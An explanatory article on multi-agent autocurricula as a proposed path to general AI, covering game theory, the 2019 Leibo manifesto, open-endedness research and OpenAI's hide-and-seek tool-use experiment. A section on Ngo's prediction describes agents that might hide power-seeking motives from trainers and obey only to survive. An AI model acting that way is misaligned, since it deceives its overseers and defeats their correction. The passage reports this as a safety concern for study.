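# Multi-agent autocurricula as a proposed route to general artificial intelligence

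## Background: learning agents, games and curricula

A multi-agent autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another as they adapt. When one agent finds a better strategy, the others face a new problem, and their solution creates a new problem for the first. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper, introduced the term. It suggested that autocurricula might supply the variety of hard tasks that general artificial intelligence seems to need and that people would otherwise have to build by hand.

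Researchers have since trained agents with and against each other in simulated hide-and-seek, the video game StarCraft II and cooperative card games, and have set language models to play against copies of themselves. Many of these agents became very strong at their own game, but it is much less clear whether their skills are useful outside it. It is also unclear whether the agents learn to work with others, to take advantage of them, or both. Judging the evidence requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning and game theory.

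### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a maze or a video game. At each step the agent picks an action based on what it observes, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game of chess or one attempt at the maze, and the environment resets after each one. The agent learns by adjusting its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

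The designer specifies what the agent should want and leaves open how to get it, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats as the central idea of the field. A chess program may receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for any move in between. Formally, the agent tries to maximise the expected total of its rewards, often with a discount for delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a reason to prefer the quicker route.

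Trial and error works badly when success is rare. Suppose a door opens only after ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time. An agent that moves at random will open it about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), and until then it gets no reward to learn from. A curriculum, which is a sequence of tasks chosen to direct learning, avoids this problem. The trainer starts the agent one move from the door, where a random move succeeds one time in four. Once the agent has mastered that, it starts two moves away, then three. Each stage adds only one new move, which takes four tries on average to find, so ten stages need about forty tries instead of a million. Real agents need many more repetitions before a move becomes reliable, but the difference in scale is the reason to use a curriculum, even though someone has to design the stages.

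### Best response, equilibrium and self-play

Adding a second agent to the environment makes the learning problem harder to define, because an action's outcome now depends on the co-players (all the other agents in the game, whether opponents or partners). If the co-players are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing even though the rules of the game stay the same.

The best policy therefore usually depends on the co-players. Game theorists define a best response as a policy that scores highest against a given set of co-players. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each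 option at random with probability one third.

In self-play, an agent trains against, or together with, current or past copies of itself. Murphy describes a chess position as a pair, the locations of one's own pieces and the locations of the opponent's. Swapping the two halves lets the same network play the other colour. The learner can treat its copy as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods still apply. Self-play needs no human opponents, and Leibo and colleagues point out that the copy is always about as strong as the learner, which makes it neither too hard nor too easy to play against. Because the opponent improves as the learner does, the task gets harder without anyone planning the stages.

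How well self-play works depends on the game. In games like chess, where both players see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss, idealised self-play provably converges to an equilibrium. When information is hidden, as in poker, or the players' interests are only partly opposed, plain self-play can fall into a strategy cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it may end with a policy that is easy to exploit. In an older method, fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. In finite two-player games where the players' interests are fully opposed, their average policies under this method converge to an equilibrium, even with hidden information.

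### Three kinds of game

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on building machines that cooperate, sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. Two-by-two tables are enough to show the differences. One player picks the row and the other the column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

In a zero-sum game, the players have opposed interests, and their payoffs add up to zero for every outcome. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ.

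| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a common-interest game, the players want the same thing. For example, two drivers who meet on a road do not care which side they use as long as both keep left or both keep right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A mixed-motive game lies between these two because the players' interests are partly shared and partly in conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use.

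| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.5 against a defector. So both defect and get 0, though both would prefer the 1 they would get from mutual cooperation. A game like this, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does, is called a social dilemma. If the same two players expect to keep playing each other, cooperation can become an equilibrium, because each can punish the other's defection in the next round.

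Games of pure opposition are rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a taxonomy of 144 distinct two-player, two-option games, classified by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine learning researchers have nevertheless studied zero-sum games a lot. By a rough keyword count, about 10–15% of the citations that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers made to multi-agent work went to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers.

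### What an equilibrium guarantees

Zero-sum games with two players have one great attraction, which is that an equilibrium policy cannot be beaten on average. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a solution of this type, and the reason for the guarantee fits in a few lines. Write U₁ and U₂ for the two players' expected payoffs and π₁ and π₂ for their equilibrium policies. By the definition of equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by switching to any other policy π₂′:

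U₂(π₁, π₂′) ≤ U₂(π₁, π₂)

Because the game is zero-sum, U₁ is always −U₂. Reversing the signs gives

U₁(π₁, π₂′) ≥ U₁(π₁, π₂)

Whatever player 2 does instead, player 1 gets at least as much as before. In matching pennies the equilibrium is to show heads half the time, and a player who does so breaks even on average against every opponent. Some games favour one side, such as the one that moves first in many board games. In these games an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of their side, so a player who uses equilibrium strategies and alternates sides still at least breaks even on average.

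This guarantee only protects a player against losing. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round. The guarantee also requires an exact equilibrium, and training on a large game gives at best an approximation. Researchers measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent could win from it, averaged over both seats. Exploitability is zero only at an equilibrium. Murphy warns that finding the best response is hard in general, so researchers usually train an opponent to look for weaknesses instead. If that opponent finds none, this is weaker evidence than a proof that none exist.

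The guarantee fails outside two-player zero-sum games because its derivation needs U₁ = −U₂. Without that, a co-player who departs from the equilibrium may hurt both itself and its partner. In the driving example, one pair of agents may learn together to keep left and another to keep right, and both pairs are in equilibrium. If a driver from one pair meets a driver from the other, both get 0, although each has learned an equilibrium policy perfectly. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that a policy from one still works against a policy from another. The problem in the prisoner's dilemma is different, because its only equilibrium is an outcome that both players dislike. With three or more players, the guarantee fails even if the payoffs sum to zero, because two players can usually gain by joining forces against a third.

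### General intelligence and the evidence for it

Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. The definition goes back to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 wrote of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". General intelligence in this sense requires breadth, so a program that plays one game better than any human may have very little of it.

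Transfer, meaning better performance or faster learning on tasks that were not part of the training, would count as evidence, so the test has to use tasks that the trainers held back. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind for agents built on large language models. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, such as haggling or organising collective action among workers, and the organisers then scored the agents on unseen scenarios. The organisers varied the rules of the situation separately from the population of co-players, because an agent can cope with a new setting and still fail with unfamiliar co-players. They also varied how many copies of the agent were present. Sometimes a single copy joined a group of other agents, and sometimes its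 copies formed the majority and had to withstand a minority who behaved differently. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled where the situation called for persuasion or for enforcing a norm.

The contestants wrote supporting code around a language model and did not train agents against each other, so the contest did not test autocurricula. It does give a standard for judging the training experiments. Success against a new opponent in the old game is weak evidence of generality. Success in a game with different rules is much stronger evidence, especially if the new game looks nothing like the old one. There is also little reason to credit the autocurriculum with the result unless an agent with the same amount of training but no adapting co-players does worse.

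### Cooperative and exploitative skill

Dafoe and colleagues define problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Cooperative skill is therefore the ability of agents to raise joint welfare with others, including partners they have not met before. Exploitative skill is the ability to gain at another party's expense by finding its weaknesses, deceiving it, or coercing it through threats or force.

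The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma quantify the difference, if the sum of both payoffs serves as a simple measure of joint welfare. Two cooperators get 1 each, for a total of 2. A player who defects against a cooperator raises its own payoff from 1 to 1.5 but cuts the total to 1. An agent's own score is thus a poor guide to which skill it has, and one also has to look at how the others fared.

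The earlier *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) defines two kinds of social intelligence by their setting. Competitive social intelligence is doing best where other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence is doing best where agents share the rewards. This distinction works for purely competitive and purely cooperative games, but it is harder to apply to mixed-motive games, where the same agent may compete or cooperate. It also matters most in those games. In a two-player zero-sum game, there is no separate cooperative skill to identify, because the total reward is fixed. Team games such as hide-and-seek fall in between, since teammates share interests and the two teams' interests conflict.

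Cooperative and exploitative skills are harder to separate in training than to define. An agent that understands what its partner wants can find a bargain that suits them both, but it can also find the partner's weak point. Sending messages that others accept as honest and detecting deception are useful to both negotiators and swindlers. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the negotiation board game Diplomacy, tries to avoid this problem through its rules. It measures cooperative capabilities by how much social welfare the players achieve, and it is designed so that the best outcomes leave little use for betrayal. Cooperative skill can also cause harm itself, as when firms collude on prices at their customers' expense.

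### Two early programs

Researchers were training programs against opponents that also learn before the current generation of neural networks. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose neural network learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Leibo and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm to play backgammon competitively with human experts. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published an experiment that used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. His creatures had jointed bodies made of blocks, with small networks to control their movements, and they competed in pairs for a cube placed between them in a simulated physical world. Each creature's score depended on how close to the cube it finished compared with its rival, and the high scorers produced the next generation, so bodies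 and behaviour evolved together. Some lineages evolved to reach the cube quickly, and others to cover it or block the rival's way, which in turn favoured creatures that could get past a blocker. Both programs produced skills that nobody had written in by hand, but those skills were limited to beating a rival at backgammon or in the contest for the cube.

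## The 2019 proposal that social interaction makes its own curriculum

Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes, Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel called their 2019 paper a manifesto, and it makes an argument but has no experiment of its own. They begin with a player alone at a 19 × 19 Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Then a second player, who also learns, joins on the same board and places a white stone after each black one. White's stones get in Black's way, and the result is a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

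### The premises

The argument that Leibo and colleagues build on this example has five premises.

1. An agent becomes only as intelligent as its environments require. Once it has mastered everything it meets, it stops improving.
2. People cannot keep building environments by hand. The work resembles video game design, and a general agent would need more and more of it. The authors call this bottleneck the problem problem.
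3. Other learning agents change the environment whenever they adopt a new strategy.
4. An agent that simply pursues its own reward therefore has to keep learning, because the behaviour that earns the most reward keeps changing.
5. The new problems keep coming, and they grow more varied and more difficult instead of repeating.

If all five claims are true, a group of learners can produce the environments that people would otherwise have to build. The paper states the first four confidently but is cautious about the fifth, claiming only that multi-agent systems sometimes generate a curriculum and that its challenges may become more complex under certain conditions.

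Part of the argument rests on a distinction between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who decides on paper just plays it, but in a simulated physical world, a player may have to learn a new skill to carry out a strategy. If a guard starts to watch the door of a house, for example, the thief's best response may be to use the window, but the thief must first learn to climb. If the guard then locks the window, the thief has to learn something else. Each change of strategy on one side gives the other side a new skill to learn, and the autocurriculum is supposed to accumulate these skills. Leibo and colleagues expect players in games with few possible strategies to approach an equilibrium and stop there.

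### Exploration by exploitation

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to pass up the best action it knows some of the time in order to try others, and its designer must decide how often. Leibo and colleagues argue that this trade-off can disappear when the environment keeps changing, because the changes other agents make lead the agent into new situations even if it always does what currently looks best. They call this exploration by exploitation.

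Some of the same researchers had tried out the idea a few months earlier. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in populations whose sizes depended on their success. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population rises with income. The agents live on many separate copies of a game, called islands, and belong to species. All members of a species share one neural network. If μᵢ is the fraction of a species that lives on island i and φᵢ is the average reward its members earn there, the algorithm shifts the population so as to raise

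Σᵢ μᵢ(φᵢ − η log μᵢ)

The φ term sends more of a species' members to islands where the species does well, while the η term keeps some members on every island. The total number of agents stays at 960, so one island's population can grow only if others shrink. When a species does well on an island, the island becomes more crowded, and its strategy may then stop working.

They tested this on a game about clams. Each young clam swims around a map of 36 by 60 squares and sees only the 15 by 15 squares around it. At any moment it can settle, after which it grows a shell, filters food and never moves again. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start. An episode lasts 250 steps, so a clam that settles in open water at step t earns about (250 − t) times a fixed rate. Settling one step earlier always earns slightly more reward, so a lone learner ends up settling immediately and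 never finds the patches.

In a crowd, however, shells that touch another clam's shell earn nothing, so clams gain by swimming away from their neighbours, and some reach the patches. The researchers then tested members of the trained species alone, and these clams swam straight to a patch and settled there. Agents trained alone with the same settings never learned to do so. Agents with a curiosity reward, a bonus for reaching states they predicted badly, found the patches now and then but not reliably. Populations fixed at 32 also found the solution, though less consistently, and their performance later declined.

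This is good evidence for the fourth premise, since the comparison includes learners without co-players. It is weaker evidence for the larger proposal, because Leibo, Perolat and colleagues designed a map on which spreading out leads to the reward. They also tested the learners in the same game they trained them in, so the test does not measure transfer.

In their other game, agents could benefit from one another. Agents eat shrubs of two types, each of which slows the growth of the other. An agent earns more for eating the same type many times in a row, and its reward drops to the minimum when it switches. Eating one type helps the other grow, so specialists in one type help specialists in the other. Four species with separate networks earned more, both in total and per agent, than one species whose single network had to learn both roles. The agents raised each other's rewards while pursuing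 their own, so population pressure can produce a division of labour as well as rivalry. However, no agent had to trust a partner or resist the temptation to betray one, which is the usual difficulty in a social dilemma.

### Rivals outside and conflicts inside

Leibo and colleagues apply the argument at every scale of life, from cells to societies. An ant colony is made up of ants, but it is also a single unit among other colonies, and the same is true of a company and its employees. They call a challenge exogenous when it comes from a rival unit at the same level, as with the guard and the thief or two players of Go. A challenge is endogenous when it comes from competition or poor coordination among the unit's own members. One of their examples is cancer, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body they belong to.

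Endogenous challenges often take the form of social dilemmas over a shared resource. Suppose ten boats fish the same lake, and an extra net brings its owner 1 unit of fish but reduces the lake's future catch by 5. The ten boats share that loss equally, so the owner loses only 0.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead. If all ten boats add a net, each gains 1 and loses 5. One boat cannot prevent this by holding back, because the other nine would still deplete the lake. The boats need an institution, which in this literature means a system of rules, norms or beliefs that changes what each member gains from its choices. For example, they could hire a warden who fines anyone with an extra net.

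The warden creates another dilemma. If he costs 10 a year, each boat pays 1 and saves 4. But a boat that doesn't pay still benefits from the protected lake as long as the others pay. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The boats can hire someone to collect the fees, but someone has to pay the collector and make sure the warden takes no bribes. Leibo and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas, meaning that solving one creates another elsewhere. They suggest that the resulting sequence of problems can grow steadily in scope and complexity.

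Several models of human cooperation seem to escape this regress, and the 2019 paper responds to three kinds. The first assumes that punishing offenders is less of a burden than cooperating. The paper replies that this may be true of farmland, where offences are easy to see, but is false of many shared resources that are hard to monitor. In the second, many people punish together so that nobody bears much of the burden, but organising them also takes effort. In the third, people contribute to protect their reputation in other dealings, which gives cheats a reason to fake a good reputation.

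These replies make it plausible that policing always costs someone something, but they do not show that each new problem is harder than the last. In the example, the warden costs 10 and prevents a loss of 40, and collecting the fees may cost only 1 or 2. The dilemmas could shrink at each level until they are too small to matter. "Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" lists a formal version of the no-free-lunch property as an open question. It also mentions simulated agents that learned to punish members who overused a shared resource, but such punishment is only the first institution in the sequence.

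### Two ratchets

Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and they answer "Perhaps not." One reason is the strategy cycle, in which agents meet the same challenges again and nothing accumulates. Training against old versions as well as the latest one helps, because agents that forget how to beat the old versions do worse. The other reason is that nothing in the mechanism is specific to humans. All animals have rivals and many live in groups, so autocurricula should exist throughout the animal kingdom, yet only humans have built up technology over many generations.

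They think the difference is that human culture has an unusually long memory, and they describe two feedback loops that could have produced it. Each loop combines a source of new challenges with a ratchet, a process that preserves useful innovations so that later ones can build on them.

The cumulative culture loop begins with population growth. Competition for the same food then leads some people to invent better ways of getting it. Humans copy one another accurately, so useful inventions spread, more people survive and the population grows again. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill by accident, such as when the only master craftsman dies.

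The self-domestication loop begins with conflict inside the group. A larger population gives free riders and aggressors more opportunities. Small societies often punished violent members, sometimes with death, and over many generations this made people less aggressive and more tolerant of those outside their family. Tolerance made communication easier and may have helped language develop. Language made punishment easier to coordinate and gossip more accurate, so institutions became more effective and could accumulate.

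Both loops depend on abilities that the autocurriculum does not provide. The cultural loop works only in a species that already copies accurately. The manifesto does not explain how to build either loop in software and lists this as an open question. The domestication loop may even reduce individual intelligence while enabling a well-ordered group to do more. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), which Leibo co-wrote, points out that members of very cooperative groups tend to become simpler. Social insects with specialised castes have smaller brains, and so do domesticated mammals. The paper suggests that the same process may have affected humans.

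### The container

Co-players can pose only the problems that a game's rules, physics and available actions permit. In noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw and soon have nothing left to learn from each other. An opponent in Go adds much more because the rules allow a much wider range of play, but even Go never requires a player to speak or use a tool. The game therefore limits the range of skills that players can develop, and the opponent determines how far they develop within that range.

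Jeff Clune, then a researcher at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, made this objection in *AI-GAs* (2019), two months after the manifesto appeared. He proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would produce general intelligence by learning as much as possible automatically. It would search for good neural network designs, learn its own learning algorithms, and generate the environments its agents learn in. He considered the environments the hardest and least studied part. He credited self-play, which already generates opponents, with major successes, but observed that the rest of the environment stays fixed. In his view, no amount of self-play in simulated football or Go will produce agents that can drive, write poetry or do science.

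Clune would therefore optimise the environments directly, but it is hard to decide what the generator should aim for. Rewarding environments that make agents more intelligent requires a measure of intelligence, and even a perfect measure might be useless early on. He borrows a comparison from two other researchers, in which bacteria are bred for their scores on an IQ test. All of them score zero, so there is no way to choose between them. His group's attempt, Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them, without a final target. It also moves agents between courses, so that a skill learned on one can help on another.

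Generated environments also have a container. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, expect POET to stop improving once its agents can cross every kind of terrain that its encoding can express. Edward Hughes had been one of the manifesto's four authors, and this paper gives a precise form to what the manifesto had left vague, namely what it means for a system to keep producing new things. An observer watches a sequence of products, such as the successive policies of a learning agent, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there is always a harder product still to come:

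for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. A television that shows random noise does not stay novel, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise. A television that jumps between unrelated channels is not learnable, because earlier channels do not help to predict the next. A strategy cycle is not open-ended either, since an observer who has seen the whole loop can predict the rest.

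Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts, and people who studied its games improved. Hughes and colleagues also call it narrow, and conclude that this kind of self-play cannot by itself discover new science or technology that combines ideas from different fields. On their account, an autocurriculum can satisfy the fifth premise within one game and still fall far short of general intelligence.

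To address the problem problem, they propose using foundation models, which are trained on huge collections of human data, to generate tasks and judge which are interesting. An agent could train on the internet or in a simulator learned from video. This would make the environment much larger, but much of its variety would come from human data instead of from agents adapting to each other.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, doubt that a larger range of environments is enough. They think systems that evolve agents and environments together produce agents that can replay a skill in a similar situation but rarely break it into parts that they could recombine in a very different world. They want to reward models for learning reusable parts and the rules for combining them, and they see a role for self-play once that objective is in place.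 If they are right, the first premise needs a qualification, because two agents trained in the same environments can differ greatly in how well what they learn transfers.

### What evolution shows

The strongest reason to take the proposal seriously is that something like it seems to have happened already. Leibo and colleagues point to early photosynthetic organisms, which released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere and so created conditions that later animals adapted to. Their 2018 paper on population pressure used a more recent case, the spread of modern humans, who first appeared in Africa between 200,000 and 150,000 years ago. By 14,500 years ago they lived in nearly every climate on land, and had learned to find water in the Australian desert and hunt seals under Arctic ice. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to many environments, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues argue, this expansion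 is among the best evidence that intelligence is possible at all. They find no evidence that curiosity drove it, but considerable evidence that population growth and climate change did.

Clune similarly uses evolution as an existence proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence without a designer. He adds that evolution needed an unfathomable amount of computation, and that nobody yet knows which of its features a process using less computation could leave out. An existence proof gives little evidence of how often such a process succeeds or how much computation it needs. People can only ask how likely success was in a lineage where the process succeeded, so our own case does not answer that question.

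It is harder still to show that social interaction was the feature that mattered. Evolution took place in a physical world with chemistry, weather and terrain, which is much richer than any game. Climate change, one of the drivers of human migration that the 2018 paper names, does not come from co-players. The manifesto's observation about other animals also counts against a simple reading of the record, because many lineages had rivals and social groups but developed nothing like human technology.

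Comparisons between species offer more specific evidence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a 2026 essay, claims that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of habitats. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues had already noted that several mechanisms could explain such a correlation. Members of large groups may face harder social problems, but large groups may also keep knowledge from being forgotten or bring together ideas from distant places. In the last two cases, a group gains by storing and combining what its members know, even if they never compete. The evolutionary record therefore makes the proposal worth testing, but it does not show what an artificial version would need.

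### Ngo's prediction

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the manifesto in his 2020 essay *Multi-agent safety*. He considers autocurricula in large simulated worlds, rich enough for complex interaction, a possible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), mainly because of human evolution. Requiring a rich world only partly answers Clune's objection, because someone still has to build that world.

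Ngo predicts that the most intelligent behaviour of agents trained this way will be behaviour that their reward function does not directly reward. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food, for example, might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions in order to gather more than their rivals. Designers want these skills but find them much harder to recognise and reward than a quantity of food. They will therefore choose a reward that has little importance in itself and rely on competition and cooperation to develop the skills.

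Ngo worries that this would make agents hard to control. If most of their behaviour comes from interaction, the reward function is a poor guide to what they will end up wanting. Hoarding resources and building coalitions would be useful in almost any such world, so agents might acquire these as basic motives. Later training for a real job, such as running a company, would be short by comparison. It could remove these motives, or the agent could learn to hide them until it had more power. Ngo thinks hiding them is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while removing them means undoing goals that long training had reinforced many times.

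Ngo suggests training agents throughout the process to follow human instructions, often against their other motives. A commenter objected that the agents might obey only as a way to survive and gain resources, which would leave the original problem in place. Ngo shared the concern but replied that it matters when the training starts. He compared starting after 20% of the process with starting after 99%, when their other motives would be much more firmly established.

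His reasoning depends on the agents developing general skills, and he notes that programs that excelled at Go and StarCraft did not seem to have them. He names GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained to predict text, as the system closest to his picture of long general training followed by a little specialisation. GPT-3 learned from human writing, without a population of competing agents.

### The proposal since 2023

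The success of language models changed the case for multi-agent training. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that models gain broad abilities from large amounts of human data, but argue that new data will increasingly be the scarce resource. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted the result, which led towards quantum physics. A single reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it settles into a routine and the data stops changing. Other agents can keep disturbing that routine, so that new data keeps coming.

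They want what they call compounding innovation, in which each discovery creates the opportunity for the next, but admit that current multi-agent algorithms do not achieve it. Arms races stall in two-player zero-sum games because the useful policies shrink to a small strategy cycle as the players improve. Population pressure pushes agents to search for alternatives but often fails to lead them to cooperative solutions. Imitation spreads discoveries, but copying is easier than inventing, so a population can end up with too many copiers. They think a system that combines competition, lasting social relationships and organisation at several levels is more likely to succeed. This is considerably more demanding than the manifesto's recipe, and nobody has yet shown that the combination works.

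*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined whether agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made lasting adaptations to the society around them. Large numbers and dense connections did not produce such adaptation on their own. A discussion site differs from a game with rewards, but an autocurriculum cannot start unless agents adapt to one another.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, restate the proposal almost in its 2019 form. They expect an autocurriculum to allow innovation limited only by the strategies the environment permits and the agents' capacity to learn. They also give each agent artificial genes and make it value other agents' rewards in proportion to the genes they share. In a two-player game, an agent's reward becomes its own payoff plus h times the other's, where h is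 the fraction of genes shared. In the prisoner's dilemma from the background section, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 1.5. Cooperating therefore increases a player's reward whenever 1.5h is greater than 0.5, that is, when the players share more than a third of their genes. This condition matches Hamilton's rule in biology.

In a simulation with 64 agents, Rosseau and colleagues found that cooperation followed this rule, and that agents without the shared reward always defected. Their reward already contained the reason to cooperate, and the agents only had to respond to it. The researchers hope that richer worlds will produce an arms race of ever better strategies, but this remains a hypothesis.

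Leibo and Graepel have also returned to the subject in *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how AI might develop after it reaches human level, towards systems more capable than large organisations of people. Large groups of interacting agents are one of the paper's four possible pathways, alongside scaling up existing systems, new paradigms, and AI that improves itself. In the 2019 proposal, agents would become general by adapting to each other, whereas the agents in these groups would be general from the start.

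## Hide-and-seek: how competing teams learned to use tools

Six months after the manifesto appeared, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI published *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), which seemed to support it. They trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other. They rewarded the agents only for hiding or finding, never for touching an object, but after hundreds of millions of games the hiders were building shelters and the seekers were using ramps to climb into them.

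### The game

The agents play in a square arena inside MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each team has one to three members. The arena contains movable boxes and ramps, along with fixed walls and rooms, and the layout changes from game to game. An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab an object in front of it and drag it along, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. The agent receives the positions and velocities of other agents and objects as numbers rather than images, but only for those in front of it with nothing in the way. It also has distance sensors that measure how close its surroundings are.

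A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite reward. For example, if the seekers can see a hider in exactly 44 of those steps, each hider ends with 100 − 44 = 56 points. The only other scoring rule is a penalty for going too far outside the arena.

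### The training

One neural network controls every agent on both teams, but each agent acts on its own observations and memory of the game. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent a separate network, the agents went through the same stages but needed more games.

The network learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that OpenAI had already used to train its program for the team video game Dota 2. Many games run in parallel, and the system records each agent's observations, actions and rewards. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. PPO limits how far one update can change the policy, because a large change based on a few lucky games could destroy skills that took a long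 time to learn.

During training, the critic receives the full state of the arena, including what the agent cannot see, which makes its predictions more accurate. The policy never receives the hidden information, so the agents play using only what they perceive and remember.

Nothing in this method is specific to tools. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, criticized this in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). He saw no groundbreaking methods and did not find the result surprising after what similar training had achieved in Dota and StarCraft. But a plain method helps the manifesto's argument, because any new skill has to come from the game and the opponents.

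### Six stages

Baker and colleagues identified six stages in the agents' behaviour. The count for the last one comes from Quanta Magazine.

| New behaviour | Team | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to get over walls | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps | Hiders | About 110 million |
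| Riding on boxes ("box surfing") | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking the boxes | Hiders | About 458 million |

A hider loses a point at every step in which a seeker can see it, and running away only delays this. A box locked across a doorway blocks the view for the rest of the game. Hiders learned to use the preparation phase to move boxes together or against walls and lock them, so they could stay inside a closed fort and collect points.

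The hiders' forts made ramps worth learning to use. While the hiders ran about in the open, seekers had little need for ramps because they could reach the hiders on foot. Against a finished fort, a seeker on the ground scores −144 whatever it does. Getting over the wall even occasionally scores better, so the algorithm could now reinforce the moves that led up to it, such as pushing a ramp against the wall and running up. The manifesto's thief likewise has to learn to climb once a guard watches the door.

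The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. This uses up part of the preparation phase, so it helps only against seekers who climb ramps. The hiders learned this in 10 million games, whereas the seekers took 75 million to learn to use ramps. The hiders were probably faster because they already knew how to move and lock things.

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after another 270 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. They could do this because the simulation lets an agent apply a force to itself even when it is not touching the floor, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can drag the box along. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built their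 fort.

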